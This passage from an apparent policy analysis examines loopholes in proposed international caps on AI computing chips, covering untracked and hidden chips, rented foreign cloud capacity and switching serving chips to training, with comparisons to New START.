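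Supporters of a total limit have two replies. The first is that untracked chips matter less over time if every new chip is registered. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the chips that existed before tracking began would make up less than a tenth of the stock after two years. But a total limit would stop this growth, so the old chips would remain a large share of the stock until they wore out. Registering new chips before capping the total would avoid this problem but would require a much higher cap.

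The other reply is that hidden chips are useful only when they run, and running them makes them easier to find. Fourteen thousand H100-equivalents running in one place would need so much power and cooling that satellites would have a good chance of finding them. This is persuasive for long training runs, because the same chips would take more than five years to reach 10²⁷ operations, which gives intelligence agencies plenty of time. But they would reach 10²⁴ in two days, and no one could count on finding them that quickly. The lower the limit on training, the more important it is to find the chips before their owner switches them on. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that if a government actively concealed a site, nobody could rule out that it held 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

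### Rented chips

A country at its limit could rent computing power abroad. If an agreement counts chips by location, an accelerator in Malaysia counts toward Malaysia's total even when a customer in China or the United States is using it. New START avoided the equivalent problem because Article IV banned both countries from basing their missiles and bombers outside their own territory. A similar ban on using foreign chips would disrupt much of the cloud industry.

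Counting a rented chip toward the customer's active limit would be less drastic, but the cloud company would have to know the customer's true identity. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would require such identity checks. Scher and colleagues instead rely on inspecting chips in member countries regardless of who rents them, so that a foreign customer could not use them for a banned training run. They add that members could stop renting to non-members if necessary.

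Neither solution covers chips in countries outside the agreement. Members would normally refuse to sell those countries more chips, which would limit the problem in the long run but leave them with the chips they already have. The United States is dealing with a version of this problem on its own. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* describes planned rules that would cover rented computing as well as chip shipments.

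### Chips switched from serving users to training

The largest reserve for training may be chips that are already in use for other work. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI developers do not use much of the world's computing power. Much of the rest is in working data centres, running other companies' models and services. The owners could switch some of these chips to training without taking any out of storage.

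Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 active chips in the worked example are training models and 80,000 are serving users. Switching all of them to training would multiply the country's training capacity by five. Adding the reserve as well would raise the multiple only to 5.7. Switching chips to training resembles upload, the practice of adding stored warheads to deployed missiles, which New START's total limit did not restrict. A total limit on chips would restrict switching only by capping the number of chips available to switch.

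A company that stopped serving its users would lose customers and revenue within hours, and the public would notice. These consequences are a deterrent in peacetime, but a government that had decided to break out might accept them or divert only some of the chips from serving users.

Five of the eight proposals would slow switching by restricting the connections between chips, so the owner would first have to rewire the building in view of inspectors. This is probably the best answer available, but researchers are looking for ways to train models over slow connections. Scher and colleagues would ban that research. If it succeeded anyway, the operator of a data centre built to serve users could start training a model just by loading different software.
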